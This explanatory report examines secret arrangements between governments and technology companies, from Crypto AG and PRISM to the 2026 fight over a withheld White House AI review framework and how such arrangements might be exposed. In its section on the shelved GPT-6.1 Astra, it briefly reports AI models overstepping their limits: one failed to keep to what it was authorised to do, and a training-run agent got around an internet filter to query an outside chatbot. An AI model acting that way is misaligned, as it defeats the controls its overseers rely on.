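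In the early 1980s, a CIA officer posing as a historian spent several days going through Hagelin's files and took away the incriminating papers. But Friedman had kept copies of his letters to Hagelin, and his papers had gone to a military college in Virginia when he died.

Partial exposure did not end the operation. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the rigging. Iran held him for nine months and released him for $1 million, which the BND secretly provided. Buehler came home suspicious and began talking to reporters. He and Frutiger appeared on Swiss television in 1994, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported on the company's dealings with the NSA. Crypto AG's chief executive denied the allegations on television, though he knew they were true. According to the CIA's history, his performance "may have saved the program". At least six countries cancelled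 or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost at once.

The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993 because it feared exposure. The CIA kept the company until 2018, and the full story came out in February 2020.

Switzerland then held an inquiry. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English translation of its main findings, shows that one part of a government can keep a secret from another. Swiss foreign intelligence had known who owned the company since autumn 1993, but only its successive heads and at most two other employees had this information. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop before establishing who owned it. No defence minister learned the truth until August 2019.

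The parliamentary committee that ran the inquiry concluded that Swiss law allowed the intelligence service to use a Swiss company in this way with a foreign agency, but that ministers should have known about it. The service had destroyed some of its correspondence with foreign agencies between 2011 and 2014, against the rules, but its operational files survived in a former army bunker. According to the committee's report, GPDel (2020), the service's director commissioned a review in the summer of 2019, before he knew about the journalists' research, but then played down the importance of the case.

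### Telephone and internet surveillance after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court's permission, and to collect call records in bulk. The agency needed the telephone companies' help. A Senate committee reported in 2007 that officials had regularly sent the companies letters stating that the president had authorised the activities. All but one of the letters also stated that the Attorney General considered the activities lawful.

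The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story back for about a year at the White House's request. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward with documents about a secret room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic. Customers sued the companies, but Congress ended most of those cases in 2008 by granting immunity for past cooperation. The former chief executive of Qwest, another telephone company, said through his lawyer that he had refused to hand over call records without proper legal authority, a refusal that had also been secret.

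On 6 June 2013, the Guardian and the Washington Post exposed PRISM, a programme that collected emails and other messages from internet companies. They used documents from Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA as a Booz Allen contractor. PRISM had begun in 2007 under a new surveillance law. Officials sent a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company had to hand over the matching messages. On 5 June, the Guardian had published a secret court order that required Verizon to supply its customers' call records daily and forbade it to tell anyone.

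Apple responded that it had never heard of PRISM. Google and Facebook denied giving the government "direct access" to their servers, a phrase close to the wording of a leaked NSA slide. These denials were probably accurate. PRISM was the government's internal name for the program, and a federal privacy board confirmed in 2014 that the companies received legal demands and handed over the data themselves. But the denials would have badly misled anyone who took them to mean that the companies gave the NSA nothing.

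Secrecy rules also hid Yahoo's resistance. The company fought the demands before the secret surveillance courts and lost in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. An appeal ruling came out in January 2009 with Yahoo's name removed, so the public knew a company had objected but not which one. Yahoo could not disclose most of the details until 2014.

### The RSA contract

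In the early 1980s the NSA reviewed academics' cryptography papers under a published procedure, but its dealings with RSA, an American security company that shares its name with the encryption method, were much less open.

Encryption software uses random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2004 RSA set one of its products to use Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator the NSA had promoted, by default. NIST adopted it as a government standard in 2006. The generator relied on two published constants, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose them could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number could use a short sample of the generator's output to predict all its later output. The researchers could not show that anyone had such a number.

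In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. The security company RSA then told customers to stop using a random number generator included in one of those standards. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract to make the generator the default in RSA's software. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the contract.

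RSA "categorically" denied that it had made a secret contract to include in its product a generator it knew was flawed. It said that it had never taken on a project intending to weaken its products, and that it had trusted the NSA and later relied on NIST. It did not deny receiving the money, so its denial and the Reuters report could both be true if RSA took the NSA's money for a generator it believed to be sound. No court or public inquiry has settled the matter, and the evidence that the generator was weak is much better than the evidence about what RSA knew.

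The table compares the cases, with the 2001 wiretapping and PRISM on separate rows.

| Arrangement | Start | Who knew | Written record | Legal cover | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | A few people at each company, more at the NSA | No agreement found, but some government memos | Assurances from ministers | 30 years | A Senate inquiry |
| Crypto AG | 1951 | A few executives and several intelligence services | None known for the 1951 deal, then a memo in 1970 | Swiss law, once Swiss intelligence took part | 69 years, with public suspicion from the 1990s | Leaked agency histories |
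| Wiretapping after 2001 | 2001 | Total not public | Letters to the companies | The president's authorisation, then immunity | 4 years | Newspaper sources |
| PRISM | 2007 | Total not public | Legal demands | Laws of 2007 and 2008 | About 6 years | Snowden's documents |
| RSA contract (disputed) | About 2004 | Unknown | A contract, according to Reuters | An ordinary contract | About 9 years | Snowden's documents, then two unnamed sources |

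### The "_NSAKEY" affair

Some suspicions of secret arrangements are never confirmed. In 1999 Andrew Fernandes, a cryptographer at a small company called Cryptonym, examined an update to Windows NT from which Microsoft had forgotten to remove its programmers' labels. Windows contained two keys for checking that an encryption module came from an approved source, and the second was labelled "_NSAKEY". Fernandes suggested that the NSA held this key and could use it to secretly install its own modules on people's computers.

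Microsoft replied that it owned both keys and that the second was a backup. It said the label referred to the NSA's role in reviewing encryption software for export. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier also doubted the theory, because an agency that wanted to get into Windows had easier ways to do it and would be unlikely to put its name on the key. No evidence has emerged that the NSA held or used the key.

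The suspicion survived partly because anyone could check that the label was real. Some cryptographers also thought a second key was an odd way to keep a backup, and outsiders could not check Microsoft's explanation against its source code. A secret arrangement was also plausible, since the Baltimore Sun had reported on Crypto AG only four years earlier. But these facts would have been the same if Microsoft was telling the truth. Suspicion in the RSA case also began with a technical oddity, but it became more credible because separate documents and sources later supported it.

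### How fast do secrets leak?

People often dismiss a suspected secret on the grounds that somebody would have talked by now. David Robert Grimes, a researcher at Oxford, tried to put numbers on this argument. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that everyone in on a secret has the same small chance of giving it away each year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose it. For a group whose size stays constant, his formula is:

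L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

- L is the probability that the secret has leaked by time t.
- t is the time in years.
- N is the number of people who know.
- p is the probability that any one of them leaks it in a given year.
- φ (the Greek letter phi) is the rate of leaks from the whole group, per year.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Grimes estimated p from PRISM, from a scandal over unreliable forensic science at the FBI, and from the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that. PRISM gave the lowest rate, about 4 leaks per million people per year (p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶), which he used for his main results. The FBI case gave a rate about 60 times higher (2.45 × 10⁻⁴).

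Suppose 500 people know a secret. At the low rate, φ is about 0.00204 leaks a year, so the chance of a leak within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.0204), or 2%. The table gives the results for other groups.

| People who know | 1 year, low rate | 10 years, low rate | 1 year, high rate | 10 years, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 2% | 11% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 18% | 51% | 99.9% |

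The original paper contained a mathematical error. Grimes had applied the same formula to groups that shrink as members die, and some of his curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that this is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016) replaced the formula in *Correction* with one that adds up the changing risk over the whole period. The numbers above are unaffected because they assume a group of constant size.

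### What is wrong with the model?

The choice of leak rate matters more than this error. For 500 people over ten years, the two rates give 2% and 68%, which are too far apart to be a useful prediction. Another reader complained in the same discussion that nobody could derive a general rate from three such different examples. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That is a fair reason to publish the paper, but it doesn't justify relying on its numbers.

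The model is also calibrated only on secrets that came out, so its estimates of the leak rate p are probably too high for secrets in general. Grimes acknowledges this possibility but argues that his other assumptions push the estimate down. For PRISM, for example, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders. If only 3,000 knew, the leak rate would be ten times higher. No one knows which error is larger. Tuskegee is also an odd example of a secret, because the researchers published their results in medical journals for decades.

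Grimes assumes that people leak independently, and makes the same assumption in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. In practice, secrets tend to come out together. Snowden exposed many programmes at once, and SHAMROCK came out when Congress was already investigating several agencies. People can also keep quiet together, because each takes the others' silence as a sign that the arrangement is proper. The telegraph executives who inherited SHAMROCK assumed it was valid and continued it.

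The formula does not account for legal duties of secrecy. An NSA employee who reveals a classified programme risks prison, while someone who reveals bad science in an unclassified laboratory usually risks only their career. This may be one reason the PRISM rate is so much lower than the FBI rate, though three cases are too few to prove it. If so, the PRISM rate already includes some effect of secrecy laws, and applying the FBI rate to a classified arrangement would exaggerate the chance of a leak.

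Finally, the model assumes that any leak ends an operation, and it leaves out discovery by outsiders. The cases contradict it on both points. Crypto AG's secret leaked in the 1990s, but the operation continued for more than two decades afterward. With Dual_EC_DRBG, two outside researchers found the weakness six years before any insider's documents supported their suspicion.

### What do the cases support?

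Grimes's main point, that small groups keep secrets better than large ones, still holds despite these objections. But the risk of a leak depends on how many people understand the arrangement, which can be far fewer than the number who carry it out. Counting everyone who works on a project therefore overstates the risk. Most of Crypto AG's hundreds of employees sold or serviced its machines without knowing they were rigged, and the telegraph companies' clerks handed over tapes without knowing what the NSA did with them.

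The cases also show that lawyers' objections do not always prevent a secret arrangement. In 1945, company lawyers advised against SHAMROCK, but their employers went ahead anyway.

A lack of confirmed leaks in the early years is also weak evidence that no arrangement exists. Even at Grimes's high rate, a secret known to 20 people has a 99.5% chance of lasting a year, so a few months of silence would be little reason to doubt that a small arrangement existed. People talked about several of these arrangements long before the public had the full story. Crypto AG's engineers and its salesman were right, but the company could deny their claims as long as they had no documents.

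## Is there evidence of an undisclosed arrangement today?

There is good evidence that the US government and several AI developers have arrangements whose terms they keep from the public, but no public evidence of a current arrangement whose existence they conceal. Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, brought against ONCD and three other agencies. On 30 October 2026, the government told the group that it had found 30 records on the review of new models and would release none of them.

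### The known arrangements, sorted

The White House is still withholding the framework. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that it would do so. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, notes that the White House also named none of the companies taking part in GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, and gave no terms. The government has listed, but not released, the records that name trusted partners. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on a website that covers AI, summarises that list.

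| Arrangement | Grade | What the public cannot read | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Published | Nothing known | CNA |
| Executive Order 14409 | Published | The threshold for a covered frontier model | White House |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Withheld in part | Most test results | NIST and the Congressional Research Service |
| The framework | Withheld | The text | Fortune |
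| Choice of trusted partners | Withheld | The names and criteria | Bot Mutiny |
| GOLD EAGLE | Withheld | The participants and terms | Protect Democracy |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Withheld | The wording of the request and the partners' names | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's promises of 30 June | Published in summary | Whether they were a condition for lifting the export controls | Anthropic |
| Request to keep new models from UK AISI | Concealed until 24 September, then withheld | The wording and the start date | Politico |

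The last row is a reason not to read too much into the table's lack of a current concealed arrangement. The request about British testers would not have appeared in a table like this one before Politico reported it. If it was a standing policy, as an official claimed, then officials and at least two companies had kept it quiet for some time.

### Keeping the framework private

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw a draft of the framework before the 1 August deadline and sent comments, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. Accounts differ on how many companies attended the 4 August meeting, where they could not copy the document. Fortune listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. Two days later, a source in Fortune's *Washington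 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) said only a handful attended. The White House held more than one meeting that day, so both accounts could be right.

The June order does not require this secrecy, since it classifies only the method of measuring models' hacking ability. But it does not require anyone to publish the framework either, as Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) points out.

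On 3 August a White House official explained the decision to Axios, saying that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This asserts that the administration may choose what to release, but gives little reason for its choice. Other defences were more specific. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) mentions national security and the fact that the document was still changing. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House also argued that security tests could contain classified information.

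Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House and the EU declined to comment when asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, and that Britain did not reply.

### Protect Democracy v. ONCD

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent ONCD, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury nearly identical requests under FOIA, the US law on access to federal records. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), it asked for the text of the framework, its legal basis, and the names of the companies that had joined it or been considered for it. It also asked for the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE.

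The group also asked the agencies to process its request ahead of others. FOIA allows this when the requester mainly works to inform the public and the matter is urgent. Agencies have ten days to decide whether to grant it. ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a sworn declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). BIS and the Treasury missed the deadline. The science office told the group to send the request by another route, and the group did so on 25 August.

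Protect Democracy sued in the federal court in Washington on 1 September. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before the judge decides the whole case. Its draft order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over whatever they could release by 30 September, along with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it.

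The group argued that it needed the records quickly because they would soon lose their value. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks, and Congress had to decide whether to renew the law that protects companies when they share information with GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) adds that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal framework.

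In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request. According to Bot Mutiny, it now wanted four things:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms of GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes

It no longer asked which developers had joined the framework or been considered for it.

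In its letter of 30 October, ONCD answered for all four agencies and withheld everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement with the group in September. If the agreement covered only what the agencies would look for, refusing to release what they found did not break it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed in early November, and no ruling had become known by early December.

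### What is in the 60 pages?

The index describes three kinds of record, according to Bot Mutiny.

| Record | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

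Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified. The government says disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with what happened in August, when a White House official called the framework unclassified and other officials showed it to companies. If it was classified at the time, everyone who was shown it should have had a security clearance.

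Officials may have classified the framework later. The 2009 executive order on classification lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes charge of the decision. The seven pages may instead quote parts of the classified threshold. The agencies could then presumably black out those parts and release the rest, but the letter says no part of any record can reasonably be separated for release.

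Exemption 3 covers information that another law tells agencies to withhold. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the same law that GOLD EAGLE depends on. The act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. These are technical details, such as the signs of an attack or a way to block one. Neither rules that the government wrote itself nor a list of customers obviously fits either term, so the claim looks weak. If Congress lets the act lapse on 11 December, that will not make these records public, because the act continues to protect information shared before it expires.

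The government has a better case under Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information obtained from outside the government. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that developers gave ONCD for national-security purposes. Companies normally keep such lists private. But the exemption would not clearly cover anything officials added, such as their reasons for rejecting a customer.

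Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including legal advice and communications with the president. It fits the draft order, which includes a discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. It fits the framework less well, because agencies cannot ordinarily treat rules they are already applying as deliberation, and the administration had said the framework was complete.

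Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework in August. He told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework "do not have executive privilege". That is too broad, because the president's privilege can cover an agency's copy of a document he or his close advisers requested or received. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on development aid, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's advisers. The White House went further with its framework, showing it to people outside the government.

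The draft order is the only record the government cites on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The administration may have thought that a voluntary programme needed no authority beyond the president's control of his own agencies, or a fuller legal opinion may exist in an office the search did not cover. The index also lists no document described as terms for GOLD EAGLE, although the clearinghouse was receiving reports by mid-July. Companies may have joined without written terms, or an agency outside the lawsuit may hold the terms.

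The 28 messages are the most informative records, even unread. Until October, the evidence that officials had a say over partner lists came mostly from unnamed sources and from what Altman told his staff. The government has now said, in an index prepared for a lawsuit, that developers sent it customer lists and that it wrote back identifying trusted partners. Bot Mutiny describes these partners as "cleared" for access before release, though the index may use a different word. This supports what people told CNBC in July, that officials were approving the lists.

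The messages begin the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and continue for ten weeks after the model's general release, so officials were still involved in choosing partners well after the June emergency. They sent one message every three days on average, and the messages average less than two pages, which looks more like routine correspondence than a negotiated contract.

One of the 28 is a letter from the Commerce Department. It may be Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which had an annex listing the organisations that could use Mythos 5 again. If so, the government is refusing to release a letter whose front page has been circulating since June.

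### The alleged OpenAI agreement

Paragraph 21 of the complaint alleges "on information and belief" that in late June OpenAI "negotiated a private agreement with the Federal Government" to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. Plaintiffs use this legal phrase when they think something is true but do not know it first-hand.

Protect Democracy's other papers show where the claim came from. The request of 7 August says OpenAI agreed to the limit "through informal negotiation rather than any public order". The memorandum, filed the same day as the complaint, states as fact that OpenAI agreed to the limit at the government's request. Both cite a CNBC article of 26 June, the day OpenAI announced the limited launch and said the government had asked for it. The three documents are therefore not independent sources. They describe a request that OpenAI had already disclosed,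 and only the complaint calls the result a private agreement.

The complaint is also unreliable on some other events. It says that BIS issued a directive which led Anthropic to suspend two models within 90 minutes. According to press accounts, the 90-minute deadline came from a phone call, and the written order arrived hours later. The request of 7 August took the 90-minute figure from the complaint in a separate lawsuit, brought by one of Anthropic's customers. The complaint says that the legal authority for the framework is unknown. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group's web page on the case, goes further and says the process has no "legal authority of any kind", which the group cannot know while it is suing to find out.

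None of this rules out a private agreement. OpenAI and the government must have settled some details, such as how to submit names and what officials would do with them, and they may have written these down. The government could have such an agreement on file without listing it among the index's 30 records, because Protect Democracy did not ask specifically for agreements with OpenAI. Its original request also sought records on participating companies, which might have included one, but it dropped that part in September. The lawsuit did not cover the NSA or CAISI, which also deal with developers.

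### Pact, process or pressure?

Three explanations could account for what the public knows. The companies and the government may have a secret agreement. They may be following an acknowledged process whose terms they will not publish. Or officials may be getting what they want through informal pressure, without any agreement.

An undisclosed pact should leave signs of commitments beyond the order and the reported framework. Companies might delay models for reasons that make little sense, or a leaked document might mention an unannounced promise. The request about British testers is the closest to such a sign, because it concerned access and both sides kept it quiet. But it was reportedly a request, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have complied without promising anything.

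ONCD's reply to the lawsuit is also slight evidence against a pact. Agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that sensitive records exist, but ONCD listed 30 of them. A lasting pact would also require some agreement among officials, and Sean Cairncross, who led ONCD until November, sometimes clashed with colleagues over how to increase oversight of the leading models, according to Hindustan Times. But officials who disagree about policy can still keep a narrow secret, as several of the older cases show.

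If there is an acknowledged process, the files should contain a finished set of rules, dated close to the deadline in the order, and regular correspondence about partners. The index describes both. This explanation also accounts for the secrecy fairly well, since a government may not want to publish its rules even if it has nothing else to hide. It fits the period from August onwards better than the other two explanations.

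It fits June less well. Officials were writing to developers about partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. During those weeks, an order outlined a process, but there were no finished rules. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Informal pressure explains this better. If officials rely on pressure, there should be few formal documents and almost no refusals, and companies should sometimes hold back before anyone asks. Lawyers writing on Mondaq predicted that staying out of the voluntary review might damage a company's reputation and attract scrutiny. The lack of refusals so far fits that prediction, but companies that wanted to take part would not have refused either.

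Officials probably improvised in June, when the recent threat of export controls added pressure, and then turned the practice into rules they did not disclose. There could also be a secret agreement, but the record so far can be explained without one.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Some people make the stronger claim that when a developer attributes a delay to its own reasons, it is really obeying a secret government order. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful test of this claim. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the model's public release, planned for October. According to Reuters' summary of that report, in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

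This explanation fits the company's other behaviour, which makes it less likely to be a cover story. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause most training and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that the company did this after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Hugging Face break-in in July was a more serious failure of the same kind. The explanation is also embarrassing for OpenAI, which could have hidden an order behind a less damaging explanation, such as a shortage of computing power.

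OpenAI's behaviour in June is also evidence against an undisclosed arrangement. When officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6, the company said so in its launch post. It would need a new reason to hide a similar request three months later, such as an instruction to keep quiet. Trump's promise that week never to "stifle" AI, reported by the Associated Press, is weaker evidence, because his administration had also opposed heavy regulation when it shut off Anthropic's models.

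The government may still have had some influence. Under the June order, a model due for release in October could have gone to officials for review in September, so they may have tested GPT-6.1 Astra and told OpenAI they were worried. The White House was also privately asking OpenAI around this time to keep new models from British testers. The index cannot settle this because its last record is from 17 September and BIS does not publish its letters to individual companies.

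But the test results alone would be enough to make a cautious company delay the model, and a secret order would not explain anything more. By December OpenAI had let UK AISI test a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had not stopped developing the series. If someone argued that OpenAI invented the test results to hide an order, that claim would fit any reason a company gave for any delay, so no announced delay could count as evidence for or against it.

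## What would reveal an undisclosed arrangement, or rule one out?

A subpoena, a lawsuit or a share offering would have a fair chance of exposing a written agreement that hundreds of people knew about, but might not expose an oral understanding among a few people. A search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence only against the kinds of arrangement it would probably have found.

The times below are rough, and most depend on whether anyone fights the search.

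| Search | Who can block it | Usual time | What a blank result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA request | The agency, unless a judge overrules it | 20 working days by law, often years | Little, unless the agency swears that it searched and found nothing |
| Congressional subpoena | The White House, or the committee's own majority | Weeks from a willing company, years in a dispute | A lot about documents, less about conversations |
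| Closed briefing for Congress | Officials, by leaving things out | Days or weeks | Little to the public, since members cannot repeat what they heard |
| Audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress | The president, for some records | Months to more than a year | Something about the agencies it examined |
| Inquiry by an inspector general, a watchdog inside an agency | The heads of some agencies | Often a year or more | Something about that agency |
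| Advisory-committee law | Officials, by consulting companies separately | Years, if it goes to court | Almost nothing |
| Securities filings | An agency that classifies the information | At the share offering, then every quarter | Something about large effects on the business |
| Statement that lapses after a secret order | The company | Until the next report | Something about the exact orders it covers |
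| Whistleblower | Secrecy laws and fear for a career | Unpredictable | Little in the early years |
| Evidence in a lawsuit | A judge, or the government by claiming state secrets | One to several years | A good deal about the matter in dispute |

### Freedom of information requests

FOIA covers federal departments and agencies, including White House offices that have real authority of their own. The Protect Democracy case confirmed that it covers ONCD's messages to developers. FOIA does not cover Congress, the courts, private companies or the president's closest advisers, so it would not cover a White House chief of staff's notes from a phone call to Sam Altman. An appeals court held in 1996 that it also does not cover the National Security Council.

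An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the US government built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine and disguised as a mining vessel. The closest precedent for a request about an AI developer is *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (Brown, 2012), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. In January 2010 Google announced that it had been hacked, and newspapers soon reported that it had asked the NSA for help. EPIC, a privacy group, requested any agreement between Google and the NSA. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had one.

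The court ruled for the NSA. A 1959 law protects information about the agency's "activities", and Brown held that a relationship with a private company is one, whichever side started it. The NSA therefore did not have to search its files or produce a Vaughn index. The newspaper reports and a former NSA director's remark that such collaboration was "inevitable" did not help EPIC, because only official acknowledgement by the agency counts. EPIC had made its request on 4 February 2010. According to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, it sued that September, lost in July 2011 and lost its appeal on 11 May 2012, 27 months after its request.

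The NSA could give the same answer to a request about OpenAI or Anthropic. It would have reason to do so whether or not it had an agreement, so the answer would not be evidence either way. Executive Order 14409 publicly gives the NSA's director a role in reviewing models, but Brown cited an earlier case in which the NSA could keep the details of a surveillance programme secret even after a president had revealed the programme.

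ONCD's list of 30 withheld records was much more useful, and a judge could learn more by reading the records in private. FOIA allows this, though judges do it sparingly in national-security cases and usually accept a plausible sworn explanation instead. A judge could read the 60 pages in the Protect Democracy case in an afternoon. The public would then learn whether the exemptions were justified, and might get part of the text. After a Glomar response, the judge has only the agency's sworn statements to examine.

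When a request produces no records, the most informative response is a sworn statement that the agency searched and found nothing. Its value depends on where officials looked, so Protect Democracy also asked for the search terms and the names of the people whose files the agencies had checked. However, FOIA lets agencies treat a few kinds of record, such as some of the FBI's intelligence files, as if the law did not apply to them, so an agency can reply that it found nothing even when it holds such records. Records about the release of an AI model would not normally be among them.

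### Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and from January they will chair the committees that can issue subpoenas. National Law Review's *The Blue Tsunami* (2026) lists AI among the subjects they are likely to investigate. Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'* quotes a prediction that they will want to question Altman and Dario Amodei about their products. The committees will have to divide their attention between AI and the Epstein files, the Iran war and Trump's business interests, all of which OPB's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans* (2026) names as possible targets.

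A committee would probably get further with the companies than with the White House. The president can claim executive privilege, and the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute an official for contempt of Congress, answers to him. Suing to enforce a subpoena can take years. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not get his testimony until June 2021. A company has no executive privilege of its own, and a private nondisclosure agreement does not excuse it from a subpoena. The developers presumably still have the 28 messages about trusted partners that ONCD refuses to release, so a committee could ask them for copies. Officials might object that the messages are classified, but Congress has staff with security clearances and secure rooms where they can read classified documents.

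Sworn testimony is also the best way to find out about conversations, because a witness who lies risks prison. The questions have to be precise, because an executive who had received only requests could truthfully deny having an agreement. It would be harder to evade a question about whether, since January 2026, any official had asked the company to delay a model, refuse a customer or change a version, and whether the company had complied.

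Congress could also discover an undisclosed arrangement through export-control records. The 2018 export-control act requires the Commerce Department to give the relevant committees the information it obtains under the act, including licence applications, when the chair or the senior minority member asks. If BIS had secretly sent a developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and the developer had applied for a licence, the application would reveal the letter.

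Closed briefings cover more sensitive matters, but the public learns less from them. Agencies must keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, and the members may not repeat what they learn. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong but could not say so, and the public found out that June from Edward Snowden's documents. In 2011 Wyden had warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted its surveillance law. A hint like that from a briefed member is some evidence of an undisclosed arrangement, but silence from members is very little evidence that none exists.

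### Auditors and inspectors

Any member of Congress can ask the GAO for an investigation, though it gives priority to requests from committees. In October Frank Pallone, then in the minority, asked the GAO to examine a government drug-price website, according to National Law Review. The GAO has a legal right to most agency records, with exceptions that include some intelligence files.

Earlier attempts to find out which companies were advising the White House failed in court. In 2002 the GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of whom his energy task force had met. A judge dismissed the case that December because the GAO had no standing, and it did not appeal. Congress gave it a clearer right to sue in 2017. Two outside groups had separately sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires government advisory groups that include outsiders to hold open meetings and publish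 their papers. They argued that energy executives had in effect been members of the task force. In 2005 an appeals court disagreed, because only officials had a vote.

Under that ruling, officials can argue that the act doesn't apply because each AI developer commented on the framework separately and none had a vote. They can also point out that the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are all officials. The act might cover the regular meetings of the companies that signed the White House Accord if officials sought their advice as a group, but nobody has tested this.

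Inspectors general can go through an agency's files without waiting for a lawsuit. Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA each have one, but ONCD, which handles the partner lists, does not. The Defense Secretary can stop an inquiry into the NSA on national-security grounds, though Congress must then be told. Inspectors also risk dismissal by the president, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. They have been better at explaining secret programmes than at discovering them. In July 2009 five inspectors general published a summary of the wiretapping that began in 2001, more than three years after newspapers exposed it.

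### Share offerings

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and must file its material contracts. It can usually leave out routine contracts, and it can black out terms that it keeps private and that would not matter to investors.

To go public, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, known as an S-1, on 1 June 2026. It published the S-1 on 26 October and began trading on 19 November, after raising more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic* (2026).

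Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It also described agreements to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

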